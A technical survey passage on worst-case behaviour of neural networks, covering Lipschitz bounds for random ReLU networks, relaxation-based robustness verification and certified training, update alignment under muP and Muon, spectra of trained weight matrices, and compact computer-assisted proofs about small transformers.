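Proofs show that real worst cases exist for random networks. If an input x has d entries and w is a random weight vector, w · x is typically about 1/√d of the product of their lengths. Moving x along w or against it, by about 1/√d of the length of x, is therefore enough to change the sign of w · x. When d = 1,024, this is about 3% of the length of x. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that such a small change also exists for most inputs to most random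 ReLU networks whose layers get narrower, and that gradient descent finds it. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the existence result to networks of many other shapes with a fixed number of layers. The proof shows that these networks are very close to linear in a fairly large region around a typical input.

### The true Lipschitz constant of random networks

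Adversarial examples give lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, while the product of operator norms gives an upper bound that grows exponentially with depth. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) left an exponential gap between the upper and lower bounds for deep networks. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) closed that gap for very wide networks without biases.

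Their networks have d inputs, L hidden layers of width N and a single output. The hidden weights have variance 2/N and the output weights have variance 1, so a random input change of length 1 typically alters the output by about 1. With high probability, the Lipschitz constant lies between two fixed multiples of

√(d × (1 + ln L)).

The factor √d is the same as for a linear unit, because the output has about d partial derivatives of size 1 and their effects add up when the input changes in the direction of the gradient. Depth matters very little, since the factor √(1 + ln L) is 1.75 for eight hidden layers and 2.4 for a hundred. By comparison, each additional layer multiplies the norm-product bound by about 2.83. For changes within a box, the worst case is of order d√(1 + ln L), while the typical size is about √d.

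The lower bound without the logarithm comes from measuring the gradient at one input. The upper bound must cover all inputs, so Dirksen and colleagues bound how much the gradient can differ between nearby inputs and combine these bounds over increasingly fine scales. The logarithm is necessary, by a separate argument. For common random biases, such as normal ones, the upper bound is of order √d(√L + √(ln N)), so it still grows far more slowly than exponentially with depth.

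The theorem does not cover the eight-layer example. It requires the width N to be at least a constant times dL⁶(1 + ln L). For eight hidden layers, even a constant of 1 would require a width about 800,000 times the number of inputs. The theorem also holds for most random networks but does not guarantee a bound for any particular one, and computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a given network is NP-hard.

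### Linear and semidefinite relaxations

Interval propagation discards all relations between units. Linear relaxations keep many of them. Let z be a unit's weighted sum and y its output after ReLU, and suppose we already know that z lies between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, y is a linear function of z throughout the range. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable, and

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

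These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU between l and u. Maximizing an output subject to such inequalities is a linear program, which standard software can solve. The inequalities also allow pairs of z and y that ReLU can't produce. With l = −1 and u = 1, for example, y can be as high as 1/2 when z is 0, although the real output is 0.

Faster methods, such as CROWN and DeepPoly, keep one upper line and one lower line for each unit. They work backward from the output, replacing each unit by its lines, layer by layer, until they have a linear bound in the inputs. Positive and negative coefficients can cancel because the methods take absolute values only at the end. In the example with x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, this gives 2x₁ and the correct range. In the eight-layer random network, these methods would give the true maximum for boxes so small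 that no unit is unstable.

This approach has a limit for larger boxes. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that a large family of methods can never do better than the best relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. To measure how good that relaxation is, they solved a linear program for every unit, using more than 22 years of processor time. The table shows the results when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, for two networks trained on handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 units.

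| | Trained on attacked images | Trained to reduce a relaxation bound |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on ordinary images | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Error rate under a strong attack | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| Upper bound, best relaxation | 61.6% | 17.2% |
| Upper bound, faster relaxation | 71.3% | 18.3% |

An exact solver, which splits the problem into cases by which units are active, showed that the first network's true worst-case error rate is between 16.3% and 34.4%. It gave a range because it ran out of time on some images, after an hour on each. For the second network, it found that the rate is exactly 14.5%.

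Salman and colleagues also compared the largest change that relaxations could certify as harmless with the smallest harmful change that an attack found. For digit-recognition networks trained normally or on attacked images, the harmful change was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified one. Untrained random networks gave similar results. Most of the remaining looseness comes from unstable units. The relaxation treats the units in a layer as if each could take any value in its own range, and loose ranges in early layers make the later ones looser.

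Semidefinite relaxations keep some relations that the triangles lose. They use the fact that y = max(0, z) is equivalent to y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. The solver replaces products of two variables with entries of a matrix constrained to have no negative eigenvalues. These entries include products of different units in the same layer, so they can represent the constraint that two units cannot reach their extremes together. Semidefinite relaxations lie outside Salman and colleagues' framework. Fazlyab and colleagues' LipSDP method uses the same approach to bound Lipschitz constants in polynomial time, but semidefinite programs require a lot of computation for large networks.

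*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presented a way past the barrier that takes less computation. The method relaxes a unit's weighted sum and ReLU together, so it uses the range of each input as well as the range of the weighted sum. Its fast algorithm proved more than the best possible method limited by the barrier.

### Training for tight bounds

The network in the second column of Salman and colleagues' table has tight bounds because it went through certified training, which adjusts the weights to reduce an upper bound on the worst-case error. Matthew Mirman and colleagues first used interval propagation for this in 2018, and Sven Gowal and colleagues made it more effective. Intervals usually work better in training than more precise bounds do. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues say this is because the more precise bounds are harder to optimize.

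The initial weights have to change, because an interval bound that grows by a factor of 18 per layer gives training a poor starting point. Shi and colleagues chose a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which keeps the average radius constant. At width 1,024 this is 0.0024, compared with 0.044 under He's rule. Ordinary signals then shrink by a factor of 18 per layer, so no single scale keeps both them and the interval bounds constant. Shi and colleagues also added batch normalization, which rescales the signals, to every layer. With these changes and a penalty on loose bounds, they needed 160 passes through the training data, compared with 2,000 for an earlier method.

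Training can make the bounds almost exact. For two linear layers, interval propagation is exact only if the n products summed in each entry of W₂W₁ do not cancel at all, which means the nonzero ones all have the same sign. If no weight is zero, the signs in one row and one column of W₂W₁ determine all the others, so a 1,024 × 1,024 product has only 2,047 free signs out of more than a million.

This restriction lowers accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using the same four-layer network. In the table, each pixel value can change by up to 2/255. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proved that no allowed change alters the answer. The last column shows how loose interval propagation is for very small boxes.

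| Training method | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images (PGD) | 81.2% | Not given | About 1,000 |
| Attacks and tighter relaxations (COLT) | 78.4% | 60.7% | About 110 |
| Attacks and a weak interval penalty (IBP-R) | 78.2% | 62.0% | 30 |
| Intervals on a small part of the box (SABR) | 75.6% | 57.7% | 5.5 |
| Intervals on the whole box (IBP) | 63.0% | 51.3% | 1.2 |

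The network with the highest certified accuracy has interval bounds that are 30 times too large. This is possible because the final verifier uses much tighter methods than interval propagation. When pixels can change by 8/255, full interval training does relatively better, with a certified accuracy of 31.0% compared with 27.9% for IBP-R, but its ordinary accuracy falls to 42.2%.

Width and depth also have different effects after training. Doubling the width of a seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.8% to 63.3%. With full interval training, networks deeper than seven layers fitted even their training images less well.

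Recent gains have been small. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) trains a network for certification while making it imitate a teacher trained on attacked images. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also uses a teacher and reports the best certified accuracy for ReLU networks in every setting it tested. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a larger set of photographs, it improved on earlier methods by an average of 0.37 percentage points. The older teacher method generally has higher ordinary accuracy.

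At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet has a higher certified accuracy than any of these ReLU networks. By design, none of its layers can increase the largest coordinate difference between two inputs, so the product of the layers' bounds is 1 at any depth.

Certified training does not always make the final proof easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) included a benchmark of difficult networks from certified training. At least 17 of the benchmark's problems remained undecided. For two others, only one competing program found a proof, after 298 and 481 seconds.

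## Sums and matrix norms after training, 2017 to 2026

A new network's weights are random and independent of its inputs, so the terms in its weighted sums mostly cancel. Training adjusts the weights in response to the inputs, and after just one step the adjustments have signs that make their contributions on those inputs add up rather than cancel.

### One gradient step

Take a layer that computes n weighted sums from n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and let gᵢ be the rate at which the network's error changes with the i-th sum. The weight that connects input j to sum i then has gradient gᵢxⱼ, and gradient descent with learning rate η changes it by −ηgᵢxⱼ. If the same inputs arrive again, the i-th sum changes by

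−ηgᵢ(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²).

No term in the bracket is negative, so the terms can't cancel. With 1,024 inputs of size 1, the bracket equals 1,024, whereas weight changes of the same size with random signs would typically give about 32. An adversarial attack gains the same factor of 32 by matching the inputs to the signs of the weights.

For another set of inputs z, the bracket becomes x₁z₁ + … + xₙzₙ. If x and z have unrelated signs, this sum is again about 32. But ReLU outputs are never negative, and two perpendicular inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one random ReLU layer. In the next layer, a step taken for one input moves the sums for the other by about a third as much, or 326 instead of 1,024.

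The update produced by an example x is a matrix of rank one, because every row is a multiple of x. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) note in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* that this matrix stretches x by exactly its operator norm. It stretches no input by a larger factor, so x is the worst case for the update.

In practice each training step averages over a batch of examples, which could weaken this alignment. Yang and colleagues measured the stable rank of the updates, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared operator norm. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix and about n/4 for a large random n × n matrix. In networks of width 300 classifying small photographs, the stable rank stayed below 10 even for large batches, compared with about 75 for a random matrix of that size. The alignment between updates and inputs did not fall much.

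### Learning rates and width

Adam, a common optimizer, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so every weight changes by roughly the learning rate η per step. If the changes are aligned with the inputs, a sum of n terms moves by about nη, and η has to shrink like 1/n to keep this movement the same at every width n. If the signs were unrelated, shrinking it like 1/√n would be enough. If η = 0.001 works at width 1,024, then at width 16,384 the aligned rule gives about 0.00006 and the unaligned rule gives about 0.00025.

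Greg Yang and Edward Hu built the aligned rule into the maximal-update parametrization, or muP, in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). muP makes the updates as large as they can be without the signals growing with width. Hidden layers start with weights of size 1/√n, as under LeCun's rule, but the output layer starts with weights of size 1/n, because changes in the last hidden layer may be aligned with the output weights. With plain gradient descent, these small output weights make the gradients in the hidden layers shrink like 1/n, so the learning rate for those layers can stay fixed as n grows.

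Yang, James Simon and Jeremy Bernstein showed that muP is equivalent to one condition on every layer. The operator norms of the weight matrix and of its update must both be of order

√(number of outputs / number of inputs).

A vector with n entries of size 1 has length √n. A matrix that maps such a vector with n_in entries to one with n_out entries must therefore multiply its length by √(n_out/n_in), which is 1 for square matrices. An aligned update multiplies the length by its full operator norm. The table compares three square matrices at width 1,024.

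| | Initial weights | Aligned update | Random signs, entries as small as the update's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of each entry | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Frobenius norm | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator norm | 2 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Contribution to each sum, for inputs of size 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |

An update that changes each weight by only 3% can thus change the sums by as much as their original size. Yang and colleagues point out that the common claim that the weights of very wide networks hardly move during training depends on the norm. They trained networks with widths from 16 to 4,096 on 200 photographs of aeroplanes and cars. Under muP, the relative change in the weights stayed about constant across widths in operator norm but could shrink with width in Frobenius norm. Under the neural tangent parametrization, which leads to the neural tangent kernel limit, the relative change in the hidden signals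 and the relative change in the weights in operator norm both fell like 1/√n with width n.

muP is useful in practice because engineers can tune the learning rate on a narrow model and reuse it on a wide one. This works only if real updates are as aligned as the theory assumes.

### Measured alignment

Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured alignment as an exponent in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*. The exponent is a if a layer with n inputs produces sums as large as nᵃ terms of the same sign would. It is 0.5 when the signs are unrelated and 1 when alignment is perfect. They trained transformers with widths from 128 to 16,384, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters, and measured alignment at three sizes. The table shows results for a model of width 4,096 with 1.9 billion parameters, trained with Adam.

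| Layer and stage of training | Exponent | Size of a sum of 4,096 terms of size 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, at the start | 0.5 | 64 |
| Feed-forward layers, any stage | At most 0.8 | At most 776 |
| Output layer at its peak, standard or neural tangent scaling | 0.7 to 0.8 | 338 to 776 |
| Output layer at its peak, muP or mean-field scaling | Above 0.9 | Above 1,783 |

The sums in a trained network are therefore much larger than they would be with random signs, but well below the triangle inequality's bound of 4,096. The peak under muP comes early in training, when a few strongly aligned updates outweigh the small initial output weights. As more updates accumulate, the alignment falls to a moderate level.

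Everett and colleagues concluded that muP's assumptions may be too cautious, yet their learning-rate experiments with Adam mostly supported the aligned rule. Under that rule, the best base learning rate was nearly the same at every width for three of the four parametrizations. Under the unaligned rule, the best base rate had to fall by a further factor of about n^0.6. But when they made each update proportional to the size of the existing weights, the unaligned rule gave lower losses. They also found that muP's special output layer is unnecessary. With plain Adam at 26.8 billion parameters, ordinary initial weights with a separate learning rate for each type of layer reached a loss of 2.572, against 2.590 for the best muP run. With updates proportional to the size of the weights, the best losses were almost equal, at 2.577 and 2.574 respectively.

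In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found that muP's assumptions fail soon after training begins. They compared the relative change in a layer's outputs with the relative change in its weights. Under muP's assumptions, the ratio is of order √n for a layer of width n, or about 45 at width 2,048. When they trained LLaMA language models, the ratio quickly fell to about 1 at every width they plotted.

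Their explanation is another case of many small terms outweighing one large term. In a batch of B tokens (pieces of text), a token's own gradient shifts its sums by n aligned terms. The other B − 1 gradients each shift them by about √n with an unrelated sign, which gives about √(Bn) in total. With n = 2,048 and their batches of 1,048,576 tokens, the token's own contribution is 2,048 and the interference is about 46,000. Because the larger term grows only like √n, the alignment that muP relies on disappears. This calculation leaves out the correlation between different tokens' gradients, which is strong at the start of training and keeps the alignment high for a while.

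If the ratio is 1 at every width, the relative change in the weights should be the same at every width, but muP makes it smaller in wider networks. Kosson and colleagues found that weight decay corrects this. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction ηλ at each step, and the weights settle where this shrinkage balances the growth from updates. The relative change per step is then proportional to √(ηλ). If a wider model uses a learning rate η that is 16 times smaller and a weight decay coefficient λ that is 16 times larger, the relative change eventually returns to its value in the narrower model. In their tests, learning rates transferred well between widths with this adjustment and poorly without it. On this account, muP's smaller learning rates mainly help at the start of training, as a gentle warmup.

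In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) defend the theory's alignment predictions. They measured how much the accumulated updates stretch the incoming signals, as a fraction of the updates' operator norm. This fraction fell during training, but after about 2,000 batches it still barely depended on width.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of norm. Everett's and Kosson's measures divide by the Frobenius norm, which rises as updates in new directions accumulate. If 100 rank-one updates of norm 1 act in mutually perpendicular directions, their sum has operator norm 1 and Frobenius norm 10. An input along one of those directions is scaled by 1, so its alignment is 1 when measured against the operator norm and 0.1 when measured against the Frobenius norm. Kosson and colleagues also studied single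 updates in longer runs, so the measurements do not directly contradict each other.

If the updates are aligned, learning rates that fall only like 1/√n seem too large, yet networks with ordinary initial weights train well with them. Haas and colleagues attribute this to the loss function. The output scores do grow like √n at these rates, but the cross-entropy loss used for classification and language models depends on the scores only through probabilities, so its gradients stay bounded and the hidden layers can keep learning. With a squared-error loss, the growing scores make training diverge.

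*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) defines its alignment exponents only at the first gradient step, where the scaling is tractable. The theory and the measurements also agree best at that step.

### Singular values of trained matrices

If aligned updates keep pushing a matrix in the same few directions, some of its singular values should leave the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law gives for a random matrix. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, looked for such outliers in three trained language models, BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. The query matrices, which help determine which tokens attend to each other, had large outliers in all three models. The attention-output matrices, which transform the output of attention, stayed much closer to the random law. In Pythia, later blocks had more large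 singular values than early ones.

An outlying singular value matters for typical sums only if real inputs point along its singular vector. Staats and colleagues therefore compared each singular vector with the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most, and recorded the largest cosine. This cosine exceeded 0.5 for the outliers of one BERT matrix, compared with about 0.12 expected for a random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions. The overlap was much lower for singular values within the Marchenko–Pastur range. In Pythia, all types of matrix showed significant overlaps after only 1,000 updates, though the attention-output matrices later lost theirs.

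Some unusually small singular values also had large overlaps. The BERT matrix has 3,072 rows and 768 columns. For a random matrix of that shape, the largest factor by which it stretches an input is only three times the smallest. Training pushed the factors for some directions below this range, so the terms summed for inputs along those directions cancel more completely than they would with random weights. Removing small singular values made the models' predictions worse, especially after fine-tuning.

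Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a different description in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their account, the squared singular values λ of a well-trained matrix have a heavy tail, with density proportional to λ^(−α), and no sharp boundary separates a random bulk from a few outliers. When a threshold in the tail rises tenfold, the number of values above it falls tenfold if α is 2 and a thousandfold if α is 4. *Diffract* (2026) reports that α lies between 1.5 and 5 in well-trained models, and that smaller values go with higher quality. The usual estimator of α performs well only between 1.5 and 3.5, according to the same paper, so values above 3.5 are less certain.

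Large singular values can accompany overfitting. A single weight more than √n times the typical size (32 times at width 1,024) is enough to produce one, because on its own it is a rank-one matrix above the outlier threshold. To detect such cases, researchers shuffle all the entries of a matrix, which destroys correlations between them but keeps their sizes. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found outliers that survived shuffling and appeared just when accuracy on new data collapsed. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) likewise treats them as a sign of overfitting. Shuffling also preserves the average entry, so a nonzero average could produce a surviving outlier without any unusually large weight.

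The boundary between bulk and outliers is uncertain too. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) estimates the random part of an attention matrix from its median squared singular value and classifies everything above the resulting threshold as signal. The paper describes this threshold as approximate, because trained weights are not random Gaussian matrices and may have heavy tails. If the tail is continuous, any cut-off is partly arbitrary. The boundary is clear in some trained matrices, such as the nearly rank-one attention matrix of a small transformer.

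### Growing products of norms

Outliers raise the operator norm, and a bound that multiplies the norms of all the layers compounds the increase. Suppose each of eight matrices starts with random weights of variance 1/n and operator norm 2, so the product of the norms is 256. Training then adds a rank-one part to each matrix, which we treat as unrelated to the random weights. A rank-one part of norm 1 leaves the product at 256, but one of norm 3 raises each layer's norm to 3.33 and the product to about 15,000. The true worst case rises that much only if the learned directions of successive layers line up.

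Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky used this product to bound the error on new data in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). Let m be the number of training examples, R a limit on the length of an input, and γ the margin by which the correct class must win. As *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) sets out, the error on new data exceeds a margin-based training error by at most about

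R/(γ√m) × (product of the operator norms) × (a correction factor),

apart from logarithms. The correction factor depends on how the size of each matrix is spread over its entries.

The margin has to be compared with the product because either can grow without the network improving. In a network without biases, doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any answer. It also doubles the product, so the bound does not change.

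Normalization layers cancel any overall change in the scale of the weights before them, so those weights can grow without affecting the output. Kosson and colleagues note that without weight decay, these weights keep growing. The product of norms then grows too, even though the network need not become more sensitive to its inputs.

### Muon and the operator norm of updates

Adam limits the size of each entry of an update but does not determine its operator norm. If every entry of a 1,024 × 1,024 update is η or −η, the operator norm can range from 32η, when the signs match those of Sylvester's matrix, to 1,024η, when all the entries are equal.

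Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, fixes the operator norm instead. It takes a running average of the gradient matrix and replaces every non-zero singular value with 1, while keeping the singular vectors. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that this is the update that reduces the error fastest, to first order, for a given operator norm. To see why, let the averaged gradient have singular values σᵢ with singular vectors uᵢ and vᵢ. Subtracting a small matrix D from the weights reduces the error by about

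σ₁(u₁ · Dv₁) + σ₂(u₂ · Dv₂) + …

If D has operator norm 1, no bracket can exceed 1, so the reduction is at most σ₁ + σ₂ + …. Muon's update reaches this limit because it makes every bracket equal to 1.

The version of Muon in *Spectral Allocation* (2026) also multiplies each update by √(outputs/inputs), the factor in Yang and colleagues' condition. For an n × n matrix with no zero singular values, the exact update stretches every input by the same factor, so its typical effect equals its worst case. The alignment, measured against the Frobenius norm, is therefore 1/√n for every input. Kosson and colleagues suggest that this constant alignment may explain why Muon needs less warmup.

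Even if each update is limited, the weights can keep growing, because many updates can add up in the same direction. Weight decay prevents this because each step then multiplies the operator norm of the weights by at most 1 − ηλ before adding at most η. In the long run, the norm cannot stay above 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) found that the singular values of the query, key and value matrices in a 0.5-billion-parameter LLaMA model were regularized after training with Muon but not with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay.

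Without weight decay, the norms drift upward even under Muon. *Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) splits the operator norm into one factor for the rows' lengths and another for how closely their directions align. The lengths caused the drift, while the directions remained well behaved. The paper's optimizer prevented the drift by controlling the row lengths. Models with 124 million to 2.7 billion parameters also predicted better when trained with it than with Muon or AdamW.

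Muon's gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from enlarging the weak directions of each update, rather than from controlling the largest singular values. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) applied the method to only some of each update's singular values, in networks trained on small photographs. Changing only the largest ones kept the spectra of the weights stable and gave an early lead over AdamW, but accuracy later fell behind even a simple form of gradient descent. Changing all except the few largest nearly matched full Muon.

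*Muonᵖ* (2026) argues that making all singular values equal discards useful information in some applications, so it keeps part of the differences between them. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), Muon beat AdamW on a small language model, where AdamW's weights lost much of their stable rank. On a vision model of matching size and training budget, AdamW's weights kept their stable rank and AdamW did better.

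### A random spectrum with aligned inputs

A matrix's singular values measure how much it can stretch its inputs, not which inputs it receives. A typical input keeps its length through eight square random matrices whose entries have variance 1/n, with no nonlinear function between them. Rotating the input side of each matrix after the first can align the direction it stretches most with the direction of the previous matrix's largest output. This leaves every singular value unchanged, but an input that starts in the direction the first matrix stretches most now becomes 2⁸, or 256, times longer.

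If we choose the remaining directions at random, each matrix is still an ordinary random Gaussian matrix, so no test on a single matrix can reveal the alignment. Detecting it requires comparing layers, or comparing a matrix with its inputs. The construction resembles quiet planting, which also hides a special vector by rotating eigenvectors.

Staats and colleagues' overlaps are a comparison of the second kind. For Pythia's tenth attention-output matrix, the spectrum lay within the Marchenko–Pastur range and the overlaps were negligible. Together, these results are better evidence of random behaviour than the spectrum alone. But Staats and colleagues calculated the main input directions from ordinary text, and a direction that rarely appears in that text contributes little to the calculation. A low overlap therefore cannot rule out a rare input that the matrix stretches by nearly its full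 operator norm.

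## Proofs about particular networks and their length, 2017 to 2026

A proof about a trained network can rule out rare inputs that make it fail, which measurements on typical inputs cannot do. Unlike a theorem about most random networks, the proof can use the network's exact weights. But a proof that checks every case is usually far too long, and shorter proofs tend to give looser bounds.

### The length of a computer-assisted proof

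Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide such a proof into two parts: a computation that takes a network's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Proving a bound for a particular network means running the computation on its weights and including the record of the run in the proof. The mathematical argument is much shorter than even the list of weights, so the length of the proof is essentially the number of operations in the run.

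This measure doesn't count the work of finding the proof. Some proofs in the study use a table of safety margins, and the simplest way to find those margins takes longer than checking every possible input. But the proof only has to include the table and a check that its margins are valid.

### Splitting into cases

Relaxations are loose because of unstable units, whose weighted sum z can be positive or negative. A prover can remove the looseness by treating z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 as separate cases, since ReLU is linear in each. After splitting every unstable unit, the prover only has to solve linear programs, and the result is exact.

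With k unstable units there can be 2ᵏ cases. Practical solvers avoid many of them by first calculating a relaxed bound for each case and splitting the case further only if that bound is not good enough.

Wider layers have more unstable units. Suppose a random network under He's rule has n inputs of size about 1 and n units in its first layer, and each input can change by up to 0.01. At width 1,024, these changes can move a unit's sum by about 0.36, which makes about 206 units unstable. At width 4,096, they can move it by about 0.72, which makes about 1,600 units unstable. The possible number of cases for this layer alone rises from 2²⁰⁶ to 2¹⁶⁰⁰.

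In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any allowed input violates a given property. To see why it is hard, we can turn any 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with one hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" becomes

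1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂).

If all the inputs are 0 or 1, this expression is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. The network adds these expressions for all the clauses, plus |xᵢ − 1/2| for every variable. Two ReLU units can compute |xᵢ − 1/2|, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The output can therefore reach m + n/2 only if some true-or-false assignment satisfies every clause. A fast verifier that could always tell whether the output stays below m + n/2 would solve 3-SAT.

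If a ReLU network violates a property, an input that violates it is a short proof of the failure, but if the property holds, there may be no short proof. If NP differs from coNP, then for every proof system and every polynomial, some true property of a ReLU network has only proofs longer than that polynomial in the size of the network. These theorems concern the hardest networks, so they do not show that trained networks are hard to verify, just as the NP-hardness of other problems does not show that their random instances are hard.

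### The largest of four numbers

When a network has finitely many possible inputs, the simplest proof about it checks each one separately. Gross and colleagues compared this brute-force proof with shorter ones on 151 small transformers. They trained the transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention layer, no feed-forward layers, and 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

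They first worked out how the transformers find the answer, which is called mechanistic interpretability. The transformer gives each of the four numbers an attention score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to combine information about the numbers. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight relative to the others by about 3.4. The largest number therefore gets most of the weight, and the transformer copies it to the output.

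The cubic proof uses part of this description. A theorem about attention reduces the problem to inputs with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last in the list and one other. If the transformer gives the right answer for each possible choice of the other number, it is also right when several such numbers appear together. The number of combinations to check then grows like 64³ instead of 64⁴, and reusing intermediate results saves further work.

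Subcubic proofs avoid checking all combinations of three numbers. They consider parts of the calculation separately and assume the worst case for each, even when no single input produces the worst case for all of them. They also count an input as a failure if another number is too close to the largest.

| Proof | Operations | Average certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
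| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, with cheaper bounds on two parts | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| Subcubic, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Subcubic, with the cheapest useful bounds on two parts | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The averaging step doubles the certified accuracy with almost no extra work. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = k and g = −k for some k between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but minimizing f and g separately gives 0 − 10 = −10. If both also depend slightly on other quantities, the proof can move the average of f for each k into g before minimizing. The large parts then cancel, and only the small variations need worst-case bounds.

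Using less computation to bound two parts saves little overall because Gross and colleagues found no way to check the copying step with less computation. Some bounds that take little computation are also useless. Two of the proofs used only singular values to bound the last number's direct effect on the output, and on average they certified about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

The cubic proof also works for longer lists. A brute-force check of a network that finds the largest of 20 numbers would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof certifies an average accuracy of 88.4% in less than two minutes.

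Shorter proofs rely on more knowledge of how the transformer works, and their bounds depend on how accurate that knowledge is. Several subcubic proofs treat the table of attention scores as a rank-one matrix, in which the scores depend almost entirely on the size of the number receiving attention. Among proofs of the same type and length, certified accuracy was higher for transformers that fit this description better.

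### One error term

The attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, which is the product of four smaller matrices. In one of the transformers, the largest singular value of the table is about 7,440 and the second is about 15. Gross and colleagues separated the main components of the four matrices and calculated their effect exactly. This left a product of four remainders that look like noise.

The proof depends on how much this product could change the difference between two scores in the same row. The largest such difference is 1.85. In the table, v is the number of possible input numbers, 64, and d is the width of the transformer, 32.

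| Method | Bound | Looseness | Cost grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders and compare the entries | 1.85 | 1 | v²d |
| Multiply three, then bound row differences | 5.67 | 3.1 | vd² |
| Operator norm of the whole product | 10.7 | 5.8 | vd² |
| Product of the four operator norms | 43 | 23 | vd² |
| Bound row differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 52 | vd |
| Product of the four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 1,500 | vd |

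The three bounds from norms include a factor of √2 because subtracting one entry of a row from another means multiplying the row by a vector with entries 1 and −1, whose length is √2. Calculating the operator norm of the whole product takes less work than calculating every entry, because the remainders have at most 32 columns or rows in the middle of the product.

The row-difference bound uses more structure. If the product is AB, the difference between entries i and j of row r is the sum of A_rk(B_ki − B_kj) over all k. The bound multiplies the largest difference within each row k of B by |A_rk| and adds the results. Any part that is constant along a row of B cancels before the triangle inequality is applied. To get 5.67, the proof must first multiply three remainders to form A. Applying the triangle inequality to each matrix separately loses the cancellation between them and raises the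 bound to 97.

The Frobenius norms of the four remainders multiply to 1,932. If the remainders were unrelated, square-root cancellation would make the Frobenius norm of their product smaller than this by a factor of about 32^1.5, which gives about 11. The actual norm is about 12, so most of the looseness in the last row of the table comes from ignoring ordinary cancellation.

At this size, a computer can multiply everything out in about 260,000 multiplications. Computing the Frobenius norms requires reading only 6,144 entries. For a language model with 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, the exact method would take about 50 times as many operations as the methods of order vd², and those would take about 1,000 times as many as the methods of order vd.

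This transformer's certified accuracy is 63.5% with the bound of 5.67 and 29.3% with the bound of 97. The transformer divides its scores by √32 before using them, so an error of 97 becomes about 17, which is as much as the difference in score between two numbers 14 apart. The proof can then succeed only if every other number is at least about 14 below the largest, which is true of about 40% of inputs. It also needs some further margin for other errors.

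### The dispute over large networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded the study, was pessimistic about proofs for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including ways unrelated to the network's task. These interactions produce error terms, and the proof has to assume the worst about each one.

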